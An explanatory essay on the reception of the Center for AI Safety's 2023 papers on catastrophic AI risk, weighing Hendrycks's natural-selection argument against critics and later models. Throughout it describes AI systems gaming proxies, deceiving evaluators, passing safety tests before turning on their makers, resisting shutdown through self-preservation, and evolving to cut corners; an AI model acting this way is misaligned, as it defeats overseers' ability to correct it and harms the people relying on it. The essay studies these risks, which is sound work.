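# How machine-learning researchers received the Center for AI Safety's 2023 papers on catastrophic AI risk

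## The two papers and the organization that published them

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, posted two papers arguing that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophes and could leave people without control over their own future. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wrote "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" alone, and it came out in March. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, followed in June. At the end of May, CAIS also released a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and the statement drew far more attention than either paper.

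Hendrycks works in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which people train systems on data instead of programming them rule by rule. Researchers in that field develop the systems the papers warn about, so they are the obvious people to judge the warnings. It is hard to find out what they thought of the papers, because a researcher who attacked or supported talk of extinction in the summer of 2023 may have been responding to the statement, or to the same claims from somebody else, and may never have read either paper.

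The overview also covers a wider range of outcomes than the statement, which is about extinction. A catastrophic risk is a risk of devastating harm to vast numbers of people, while an existential risk is a risk of harm from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the clearest existential case, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count others, such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, or a gradual dependence on AI that leaves people unable to run their own affairs. In one of the overview's stories, an engineered virus kills millions, which is a catastrophe that humanity would probably survive. A researcher can therefore agree with much of the overview and still refuse to sign the statement.

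### CAIS and the events of 2023

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. On its *About us* page, CAIS divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Field-building means getting more people to work on AI safety, which CAIS does by lending computing power to outside laboratories and running courses, competitions and fellowships. Advocacy means advising governments and companies and raising public awareness, and it has since come to include lobbying. In the publication list in *CAIS AI Safety Research*, CAIS separates technical papers, which report experiments, from "conceptual" papers, which draw on safety engineering, international relations, philosophy and other fields outside computer science. It lists both of the 2023 risk papers as conceptual.

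Hendrycks posted the natural-selection paper on 28 March. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published what became known as the extinction statement, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most prominent signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS noted in the release that leaders from Meta had not signed.

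The statement gives no reasons, so researchers could sign it without believing anything about evolution, arms races or deceptive machines. Nobody could have signed in response to the overview, which did not yet exist. The list of names is therefore weak evidence about the two papers, though it is good evidence that many eminent researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously.

On 31 May, one day after the statement, *TIME* published Hendrycks's essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). The essay opens with the statement, then describes an imagined chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then gives it the whole inbox, then the bank accounts, and finally open-ended jobs such as planning a marketing campaign. Rival firms that hold back fall behind, and the executive ends up in charge only in name. The rest of the essay is a short version of the natural-selection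 paper. Many people who encountered the Darwinian argument that summer must have read it in this shorter form, presented alongside a statement about extinction.

The overview came out on 21 June. CAIS introduced it in *AI Safety Newsletter 11*, a bulletin billed as "no technical background required", opening with a poll in which 42% of chief executives at a Yale summit agreed that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The text was also posted as *Catastrophic Risks From AI* on the Alignment Forum, where people who already work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) share and discuss research. The newsletter reaches the general public and the forum reaches specialists who mostly share CAIS's concern, two groups that don't include the ordinary machine-learning academic.

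The authors kept revising the overview until October. The final version cites a September 2023 talk by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), so anyone who replied in June or July was responding to a somewhat different text.

### What the overview contains

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort the sources of catastrophe into four categories, each with its own type of cause. People may intend the harm, or their environment may push them into it, as when rivals force each other to move too fast. The harm may also be accidental, or it may come from inside the AI system, if the system pursues goals its makers did not want.

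| Category | Cause | Main hazards | Invented stories | Some of the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Bioterrorism, AI agents that someone unleashes on purpose, mass persuasion, concentration of power | Extremists use a leaked biology model to make a virus | Restricted access to dangerous capabilities, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Military arms race, corporate competition, evolutionary pressure | A false alarm sets off an automated war; an economy of AIs slips out of human hands | Safety regulation, international agreements, public control of general-purpose AI |
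| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accidents in complex systems, weak safety culture, exaggerated claims of safety | A company overrules its risk officer, and terrorists later exploit its model | Outside testers, a chief risk officer, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Proxy gaming, drifting goals, power-seeking, deception | An AI passes every safety test, then turns on its makers once they depend on it | No open-ended tasks in high-risk settings, an international off-switch, research on honesty and transparency |

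For each category of risk, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the hazards, tells one or two short stories about how things could go wrong, makes suggestions, and finishes with an ideal scenario it calls a "positive vision".

The discussion of proxy gaming in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" is typical of how the paper builds a case. Proxy gaming means scoring well on a stand-in measure while missing the goal it stands for. The paper's first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where colonial officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. The second is a system that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. It circled one spot, hitting the same three targets for points, and never finished the race. The paper then argues that more intelligent systems will find more loopholes, that people will give them more power to act,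 and that at the extreme a very capable system could pursue a flawed goal without regard for human life. This last step is a forecast, and readers can reject it while accepting the two documented examples.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws much of its supporting material from history, including the *Challenger* explosion, Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, the Ford Pinto and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. It also cites a smaller number of published results on AI systems. As is normal for a survey, it contains no new experiments or theorems, so a machine-learning reviewer can't make the usual checks, such as whether a result holds up against a fair comparison or whether someone else can reproduce it.

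Of its four categories of risk, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" presents the AI race as the most worrying. It says that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that nations and companies could not agree to end their AI races. Part of the chapter on this category relies heavily, as the paper acknowledges, on "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", so an objection to the evolutionary argument also applies to that part of the overview. The chapter could still be defended on other grounds, since its account of companies and armies cutting corners under pressure does not depend on the evolutionary argument.

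The overview criticizes machine-learning researchers and proposes changes to how they work. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write that most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce the overall risk from AI. They describe "accelerationism", the wish to speed up AI development and resist restrictions on it, as alarmingly common among leading researchers and technology executives, and they quote Sutton and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on AI superseding humanity. Under their proposals, review boards inside AI companies would check research for dangerous uses before publication, developers would have to show that a system poses minimal risk before releasing it openly, and companies would assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety. Machine-learning researchers publish and share code freely, so they had reasons to care about these proposals whatever they thought about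 extinction.

### The natural-selection paper in brief

The natural-selection paper is narrower and develops a single argument at length. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the general conditions for natural selection, that competition among companies and militaries will decide which systems spread, and that the ones that spread will tend to be selfish. He calls a system selfish if it tends to spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes a person's job counts as selfish even if it has no notion of what a person is. Hendrycks argues that humanity could lose control of its future if such systems become more intelligent than humans. He proposes careful design of AI agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that reward cooperation.

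### Written for the public, and never peer reviewed

In a footnote to each paper, the authors explain that they wrote it for a wide audience, unlike most of their work, which is for empirical AI researchers.

Both are also preprints, meaning papers posted publicly without having passed a journal's or conference's peer review. Machine-learning researchers routinely post their work on the public server arXiv before review, but they usually also submit technical papers to a conference, where several anonymous researchers score them and often demand changes. Neither of the CAIS papers appears to have gone on to a journal or a conference. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper from almost two years later, still cites the overview as a preprint. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) listed conference honors beside two of its technical papers, but listed the *Wall Street Journal*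 beside the overview and the *TIME* essay beside the natural-selection paper. CAIS's own publication list shows no venue for either paper, but this is weak evidence because the list shows no venues for the technical papers either.

Hendrycks also reworked the overview as the opening chapter of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook from the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. The chapter, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, keeps the four categories and the stories but softens some of the language. The paper's abstract mentions the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans," while the chapter refers to systems that may outperform humans in many tasks. Academic presses vet their books, but they don't put chapters through the competitive review that machine-learning conferences apply to papers. The printed endorsements come from Bengio, the machine-learning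 researcher David Krueger, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who recommends the book even to readers who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments. Because book endorsements are meant to be favorable, Barak's hint of disagreement is probably the most informative part of them.

The footnote changes what one can infer from the academic record. There is no sign that the Center submitted the papers to a conference, so the lack of a conference version does not show that reviewers rejected them. The shortage of detailed rebuttals by machine-learning researchers does not show agreement or contempt either, because academics mostly answer work that appears in their own venues and affects their own results, rather than popular writing. Since the papers were written for the public, they did not go through the process in which the field normally records its judgments, and readers have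 to piece together the field's view from scattered remarks, surveys, citations and reading lists.

The papers are still open to technical criticism despite the footnote. They make claims about how trained systems behave and how developers choose between them, which machine-learning researchers understand better than almost anyone. The papers also call for laws and treaties based on those claims. If the simplified style leaves out a step that the argument needs, a specialist can fairly point that out.

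### The earlier plan for winning over the field

Two years earlier, Hendrycks had tried a very different way of reaching machine-learning researchers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, lists research problems for the field in areas such as making systems robust to attack and detecting unfamiliar inputs. In issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment, Hendrycks explained that the aim was to have more than a third of the machine-learning research community working on safety. Hendrycks thought that arguments from "alignment philosophy" would not achieve this, but that interesting problems might if good work on them brought prestige.

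Hendrycks and the co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people in all areas), because for most academics research devoted only to AGI was "a nonstarter". They kept existential risk implicit to prevent what Hendrycks called "needless dismissiveness". In the newsletter, whose readers already cared about such risks, Hendrycks explained how the research related to them. Robustness to attack matters, Hendrycks argued, because a powerful system will exploit any flaw in the measure used to train it. Hendrycks also argued that honesty matters because honest models are less likely to fake good behavior until they can get away with something else.

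The 2023 overview's suggestions for research on rogue AIs include robustness, honesty and the detection of hidden functions, all of which were on the 2021 list. The presentation had changed much more than the technical agenda, with existential risk now stated openly and put first. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already moved in this direction with *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which addressed researchers but put existential risk in the title.

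In 2021, Hendrycks in effect predicted that talking openly about existential risk would put academics off. The 2023 papers are an imperfect test of that prediction, because by then ChatGPT had made the subject familiar and Hinton and Bengio were voicing the same fears in public. A warmer reception than Hendrycks expected would therefore not show that the prediction was wrong in 2021.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had published machine-learning research for years before the risk papers appeared. In 2016, Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a widely used baseline for detecting inputs unlike a system's training data. In 2019, he and Thomas Dietterich published a test of how well image classifiers handle blur, noise and similar damage. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", with Hendrycks as first author, appeared in 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its multiple-choice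 test, MMLU, became a standard way to compare language models. Mazeika had worked with Hendrycks since 2018 on detecting anomalies and on agents that behave morally in text-based games. Woodside had a shorter record. This earlier work probably got the risk papers a hearing that an outsider would not have had, though researchers could respect Hendrycks's benchmarks without sharing his views on evolution.

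CAIS kept to its earlier plan even as it turned to the public. On 6 April 2023, nine days after the natural-selection paper, a team including Hendrycks and Woodside posted MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures how often AI agents deceive, break rules or seek power while playing text-based games. It addresses a worry close to that of the natural-selection paper, but with scores that other researchers can reproduce or dispute. ICML, another of the field's leading conferences, accepted it for an oral presentation. Machine-learning researchers could run the benchmark, improve on it or find fault with it without taking a position on whether natural selection favors AIs over humans.

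## The natural-selection argument and the demand for a formal model

The natural-selection paper's argument depends on two premises. The first is that competition will wear down careful developers' safety measures and leave natural selection to shape AI. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Hendrycks argues that a few developers who build altruistic agents won't change the outcome, because selfish agents will outcompete theirs. He doesn't try to predict how future systems will work inside. He points out that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and he thinks one can predict which traits will spread without knowing the engineering.

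### How AI systems meet the conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions do not require genes, and one of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Chrome gained tabs, video support and pop-up blocking, users switched to it, and Microsoft eventually abandoned Internet Explorer and moved to a browser built on the technology behind Chrome.

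Hendrycks expects variation among AI systems because he expects there to be many of them, rather than one that suddenly overtakes the rest. Companies, armies and private users will want different agents, and a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than any single one. Retention is easy to satisfy because developers copy and adapt models and imitate each other's. Even a model trained from scratch inherits the architecture, data and training methods that worked for earlier models. Fitness here means how widely a system spreads, and some systems plainly spread more than others.

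Few machine-learning researchers would dispute any of this, but it doesn't establish much. Hendrycks's table of evolving things includes car designs, musical genres and legal systems, and he says many of them pose no risk to people. He thinks AI agents are different because they can act in the world, could eventually manage without people, and compete with people for work.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection could spread dangerous traits among AI systems. He names four traits that could help a system survive: being useful, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power. A system that a company relies on for its daily operations is more likely to survive than one it can easily turn off. He also compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it should do at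 least as well. That holds only while the extra options are profitable. Hendrycks allows for this when he describes an agent that risks getting caught only if the fines are smaller than the profits, so the outcome depends on how well the law is enforced.

His historical evidence is that AI has become less transparent as it has improved. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself the game and played better, but nobody could work out its reasoning by reading the code, and large language models have since developed abilities their makers did not plan. Developers accepted the loss of transparency each time because the new systems performed better. This is a fair example of competition working against safety, though an opaque system isn't necessarily deceptive or power-seeking.

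### Why selfishness is supposed to win

Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would die out because its carriers would leave fewer offspring. Natural selection doesn't require lions to intend this outcome, and Hendrycks thinks it wouldn't require AIs to either.

But animals also cooperate. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks therefore goes through the mechanisms biologists use to explain cooperation and argues that these mechanisms will not protect people from AI.

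Reciprocity, whether through returned favors or a good reputation, lasts only while the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks people will have little to offer far more capable AIs, and notes that people don't trade favors with ravens. Kin selection favors helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the ratio of what the helper loses to what the relative gains. (Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, so kin selection would lead AIs to favor each other. Group selection would also work against humans. Groups made up only of AIs would beat mixed groups to which humans added nothing, and animals that cooperate within a group, such as chimpanzees, can be vicious to outsiders.

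Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent systems would become moral on their own. That would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. He doubts that anyone should count on all three conditions holding. A utilitarian AI, for instance, might conclude that digital minds could experience more pleasure than humans with the same space and energy.

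Much of this argument depends on a future in which AIs no longer need anything from people. Until then, people supply the electricity, money and permission that AIs need to run, so reciprocity could work quite well. The argument is therefore much stronger for the late stages of AI development than for the years in which people will be deciding what to build.

Hendrycks ties selfishness to the spread of information, so the word also covers behavior that people wouldn't ordinarily call selfish. His example, in an appendix, is a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because it protects relatives that share its genes. In the *Evolutionary Pressures* section of his later textbook, he still holds that information is the level of selection that matters for AI, and that selection at that level tends to produce selfish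 behavior. By the same reasoning, though, an assistant that companies copy because it serves its users faithfully is as selfish as the bee, yet does no harm. The step from selfish information to dangerous behavior requires the further claim that systems spread better by harming people than by serving them.

### The proposed remedies

Hendrycks recommends layering several imperfect remedies so that each covers for the others' failures, because he does not think any single one would work. He starts with the objectives developers train AI systems to pursue. A badly chosen objective makes proxy gaming more likely, and a system with a narrow objective may sacrifice everything that objective leaves out. One of his suggestions is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows the outcome of their bargaining. Each theory gets seats according to how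 likely people think it is to be true.

Objectives can't remove every deceptive trait, because a system that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the system, including tools for inspecting neural networks and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the unacceptable ones. He wants AIs to be honest too, but warns that evolution could favor systems that deceive themselves and then sincerely report falsehoods.

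The remaining remedies are institutional. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and sign treaties on its military uses. Hendrycks also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that would restrain any member trying to dominate the rest, much as human groups have banded together against would-be tyrants. He concedes that such a group might collude against humans. In his conclusion he asks for more safety research, a delay of several decades before anyone gives AIs rights, and cooperation between companies and nations to remove the competitive pressure. The request for cooperation follows most directly from his argument, since he blames competition for the selection.

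### The Price equation

Hendrycks writes that the Price equation formally justifies each of the three conditions. George Price published the equation in 1970, and it applies to any population in which some things leave more descendants or copies than others. Hendrycks describes it only in words. Written out, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the value of some trait in one individual, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
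- w is an individual's fitness, meaning the number of descendants or copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.
- Δz is the difference between the average trait value of an individual's descendants and the individual's own value.
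- E stands for the average over the population, so E(wΔz) is the average of Δz with each individual weighted by its number of copies.

The covariance term is the selection term. The other is the transmission term, which measures how the trait changes as it passes from one generation to the next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI systems break rules when it is useful (z = 1) and half never do (z = 0). Each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 copies (w = 1.2) and each of the others leaves 1.0 (w = 1.0), so the average fitness is 1.1. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product, 0.6, minus the product of their averages, 0.55, which is 0.05. Dividing this by the average fitness gives 0.045, so the share of rule-breakers rises from 50% to 54.5%. The table adds two variations.

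| Illustration | Copies per rule-breaker and per other system | Selection term | Transmission term | Rule-breakers after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules pays | 1.2 and 1.0 | +4.5 points | 0 | 54.5% |
| Buyers punish it | 0.9 and 1.0 | −2.6 points | 0 | 47.4% |
| It pays, but developers correct 10% of the new rule-breakers | 1.2 and 1.0 | +4.5 points | −5.5 points | 49.1% |

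If nobody interferes in the first case, rule-breakers make up about 86% of the population after ten generations. With the 10% correction, their share falls only to 40% and stays there, because their advantage over the average system grows as they become rarer. To eliminate them, developers would have to correct more than one in six rule-breakers in every generation.

In all three cases, the systems vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. These are Lewontin's conditions, and they establish that selection occurs but don't determine its direction, which depends on the sign of the covariance and on what happens in transmission. Hendrycks gives too little attention to direction when he concludes that, since natural selection is assured, only its intensity is in question, and that it will be intense if AIs adapt fast, differ widely and face fierce competition. If buyers punish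 rule-breaking, more intense selection only removes the rule-breakers sooner. Hendrycks does argue about direction elsewhere, with the lions and the agents under looser constraints, but the equation doesn't support those arguments.

The appendix restates the conditions more strictly, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and requires variation to carry over "without developmental bias". This amounts to setting the equation's transmission term to zero. A company that trains a bad trait out of each new version introduces such a bias. Several of Hendrycks's own remedies do the same, while others, such as fines and bans, change fitness.

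### Tyler Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper in April 2023 with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He called Hendrycks a serious person but wrote that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found the paper so convincing. Cowen admitted that many of his own papers also rely on verbal arguments, but he wanted a model here because evolutionary biology and economics both have many. He asked why Hendrycks would leap to such extreme conclusions without one.

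Cowen named two things that any model should include. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, as they already did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some users might want a ruthless agent, but Cowen did not look for ruthlessness when hiring research assistants and doubted that most people do. The outcome might vary by context, with finance bots worse than others, or the whole system might be decentralized and fairly cooperative. Cowen thought that which outcome to expect was the main question the paper had to address.

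In terms of the Price equation, Cowen was asking about the sign of the covariance. Hendrycks does address this, and Cowen gives him too little credit. The revised paper lists usefulness first among the traits that spread, followed by the appearance of usefulness. Developers train AIs by rewarding answers that people think are right, so the AIs learn to repeat people's mistakes. Hendrycks therefore predicts systems that tell users what they want to hear. Later research on flattery by chatbots bears on this prediction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which appeared two months after Cowen's post, adds the "survival of the most addictive", the competition among online services to hold people's attention, which may leave users worse off even though they choose the products freely.

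*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Cowen about the direction of selection. It argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and gives it no urge to control anyone. But it also warns that a chatbot that agrees with everything can draw a vulnerable user deeper into delusion, and it links such conversations to cases of psychosis and suicide. Selection for pleasing people can evidently do serious damage, though far less than AIs displacing humanity would.

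Cowen also wanted a model to include principal-agent contracts. In these contracts, one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose effort is hard to observe, and pays it according to results. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can let it bear all the gains and losses, which gives it every reason to do the job as well as possible. An agent that dislikes risk needs some insurance against bad luck, which weakens its incentive, so it shirks somewhat but usually still does a fair amount of work. Cowen added that people would stop investing in AIs that shirked altogether, which is again a form of selection.

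Hendrycks doesn't model contracts. His closest answer is in the passage on deception, where he argues that punishment doesn't eliminate bad behavior in agents that can tell when they are being watched. Human societies have punished aggression and cheating for thousands of generations, and both persist because people hold back when they might be caught. This is a reasonable worry about any contract that depends on checking results, but it doesn't show how much shirking or cheating would remain under a good contract, which a model could be used to estimate.

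Cowen also found the anecdotes weak. The paper's section on incentives opens with a dog in Paris that supposedly pushed children into the Seine so it could rescue them and earn a steak. It then describes residents of colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, a story Cowen thought was probably false. He is right that two odd stories provide little evidence about which AI assistants people will invest in. But he did not mention the paper's next example, a boat-racing system, which is a real case from AI research.

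Finally, Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and offered to talk him down to 79%. Cowen asked how robust and well validated a model should be before the director of the Center for AI Safety announced such a number, and what standards of risk communication Hendrycks was following.

The figure does not appear in the paper, and a reader could not calculate it from what the paper provides. That would require estimates of how much faster harmful systems spread than safe ones, how often developers correct them, and how much damage the remaining ones do. In the illustration above, raising the correction rate from 10% to 17% eliminates rule-breakers that would otherwise permanently make up 40% of the population. The support for a probability above 80% must therefore come from outside the paper. The paper is more cautious in places, and calls its central story speculative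 and "far from certain".

### Objections from within AI

Cowen is an economist, and the best-known objection to the evolutionary argument from a machine-learning researcher predates the paper by three and a half years. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In animals the two developed together, because intelligence evolved as a way to survive and reproduce. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. They pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun were more worried about weapons and lost jobs.

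LeCun made a similar case on Twitter after the release of ChatGPT. He compared future AI systems to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want to replace the boss. Both this comparison and the 2019 article, which predates the Center's papers, were replies to fears of AI takeover in general.

Hendrycks answers that selection is happening now, among AI products. Zador and LeCun may be right that nothing in the history of AI up to 2019 would have produced a survival instinct, but that doesn't settle what happens once companies keep copying whichever agents do best. Selection also doesn't require an instinct, because a system that is merely awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one that isn't. But Hendrycks never shows that businesses would buy such systems, and they might well pay more for an agent that stops when told to.

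In an exchange reported in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton gave a different reason to expect self-preservation. Asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It doesn't depend on evolution, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. If Hinton is right, Zador and LeCun's argument fails even without selection among AIs, and there is reason to worry about self-preservation whether or not Hendrycks's Darwinian argument succeeds.

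Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, objects to the argument's account of what selection acts on. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he had criticized the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single rational agent with its own aims. In a later essay, quoted in the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that struggle to survive. A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it scores better on a task, and nothing in that step rewards the model for staying in existence. Drexler adds that a modern AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear, and such a product has no lasting self to preserve.

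Hendrycks could accept most of this description. Architectures and training methods are information, and he counts their reuse as retention, even if every individual model is new. Drexler's point is a stronger objection to the comparison with animals. A lion's genes spread because the lion survives and breeds, whereas a training method spreads because engineers like its results. Selection of this kind could still favor methods that produce deceptive models, if the deception fools the engineers, but it gives much less reason to expect a model that fights for its own survival.

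All these objections are based on the idea that people do the selecting. Hendrycks addresses this in the appendix, in a discussion of artificial selection. He argues that training can't remove traits that a system hides, and that a developer who does breed a harmless agent may lose out to a rival who doesn't try. He adds that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to replace it. He also rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection as unproductive, because people under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

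The point about rivals is good, and Zador and LeCun have no answer to it. But rejecting the distinction weakens Hendrycks's argument more than he seems to realize. If "natural selection" includes customers choosing the assistant they like best, then it certainly applies to AI, but the lions and cuckoos are no longer much evidence of what it will produce. Dogs would be just as good a comparison, and Boudry and Simon Friederich make roughly this reply in *The Selfish Machine*, where they compare AI development to domestication.

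### Models built since

Two papers from 2026 supply parts of what Cowen asked for. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026), of University College London's institute of neurology, cites Hendrycks among the sources of concern about AI evolution and builds a formal model of it. In the model, each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. The population changes from one generation to the next according to y(t+1) = QFy(t), where y(t) lists the amount of each program at time t and F contains the fitness that people assign to each program. Q, which people do not control, contains the probability that a given program designs a given successor.

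Harris first derives the Price equation for ordinary biological evolution and uses it to show that average fitness is sure to rise only if there is no mutation. Self-designing AI is far from that case, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. Fitness can even fall forever if each program designs exactly one successor that is a little worse than itself, because selection then has no competing variants to act on.

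Harris adds two assumptions to get steady improvement. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only reproduces itself. Good designs then never get lost, and average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable program can attain. That is good for people only if fitness matches what they want. Harris also shows that a single disastrous program can outweigh everything else if the harm it could do has no limit.

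The result closest to Hendrycks's argument concerns deception. It assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts that develop independently, one earned by real capability and the other by fooling the people who judge it. Total fitness approaches its maximum, which requires both parts to be at their maximum, so evolution drives both capability and deception to their highest reachable levels. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still learn to game the tests, but fooling human judges would no longer help them spread.

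In this model, people choose which AIs multiply, which was Cowen's first ingredient. The result is less comforting than he expected, because human approval is what rewards the deception. But Harris assumes that deception adds to fitness, so the model can't show whether it does in practice or by how much. If judges caught and punished most attempts, the result would not apply. The model also leaves out contracts, communication between AIs and any response by people to what the AIs do, and it doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe.

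The other paper, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), reports an experiment. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues note that warnings about AI evolution, including those in both CAIS papers, have remained largely abstract. They set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In every round the agents worked on an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

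In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. A third, neutral population had no money, and the researchers replaced two of its agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Population | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
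|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The same model under otherwise the same conditions evolved in opposite directions, depending on what the market paid for. In the market with fines, the surviving prompts instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations. Where tokens cost money, the surviving prompts included lines like "You are a silent calculator". The agents were not told how the payments worked and had no memory from one round to the next, so they could not have planned these changes.

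The neutral population illustrates the transmission term of the Price equation. Its accuracy rose without selection, apparently because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, chance could also explain the rise. Pilgrim and colleagues included this population to avoid mistaking such a bias for selection. They attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but not the rise in token use in the market with fines for wrong answers.

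The collapse in accuracy is the most worrying result because the market produced it just by charging for tokens, without rewarding wrong answers. Agents that write out less of their working use fewer tokens but make more mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the surviving agents, which are cheap to run and nearly useless to the customer, with the selfish behavior Hendrycks described. The resemblance depends on customers who pay for every answer and never check one. Cowen would presumably object that real buyers of arithmetic would go elsewhere long before nine answers in ten were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the work, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't verify it.

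## Replies in philosophy and biology journals

Zador, LeCun, Drexler and Cowen all assumed that people decide which AI systems spread, but they made the point briefly and for general readers. The philosophers Maarten Boudry, then at Ghent University, and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen developed it at length in *The Selfish Machine*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They praise Hendrycks for adopting a rigorous definition of natural selection, which many earlier writers on evolving machines lacked. They accept that AI development fits this definition, but not that selfish and power-hungry AIs will result.

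Neither Boudry nor Friederich is a machine-learning researcher. In a forum post, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry says he is no AI expert but has published on biological and cultural evolution. He adds that Friederich worries about AI much more than he does, and that the two had spent years trying to persuade each other.

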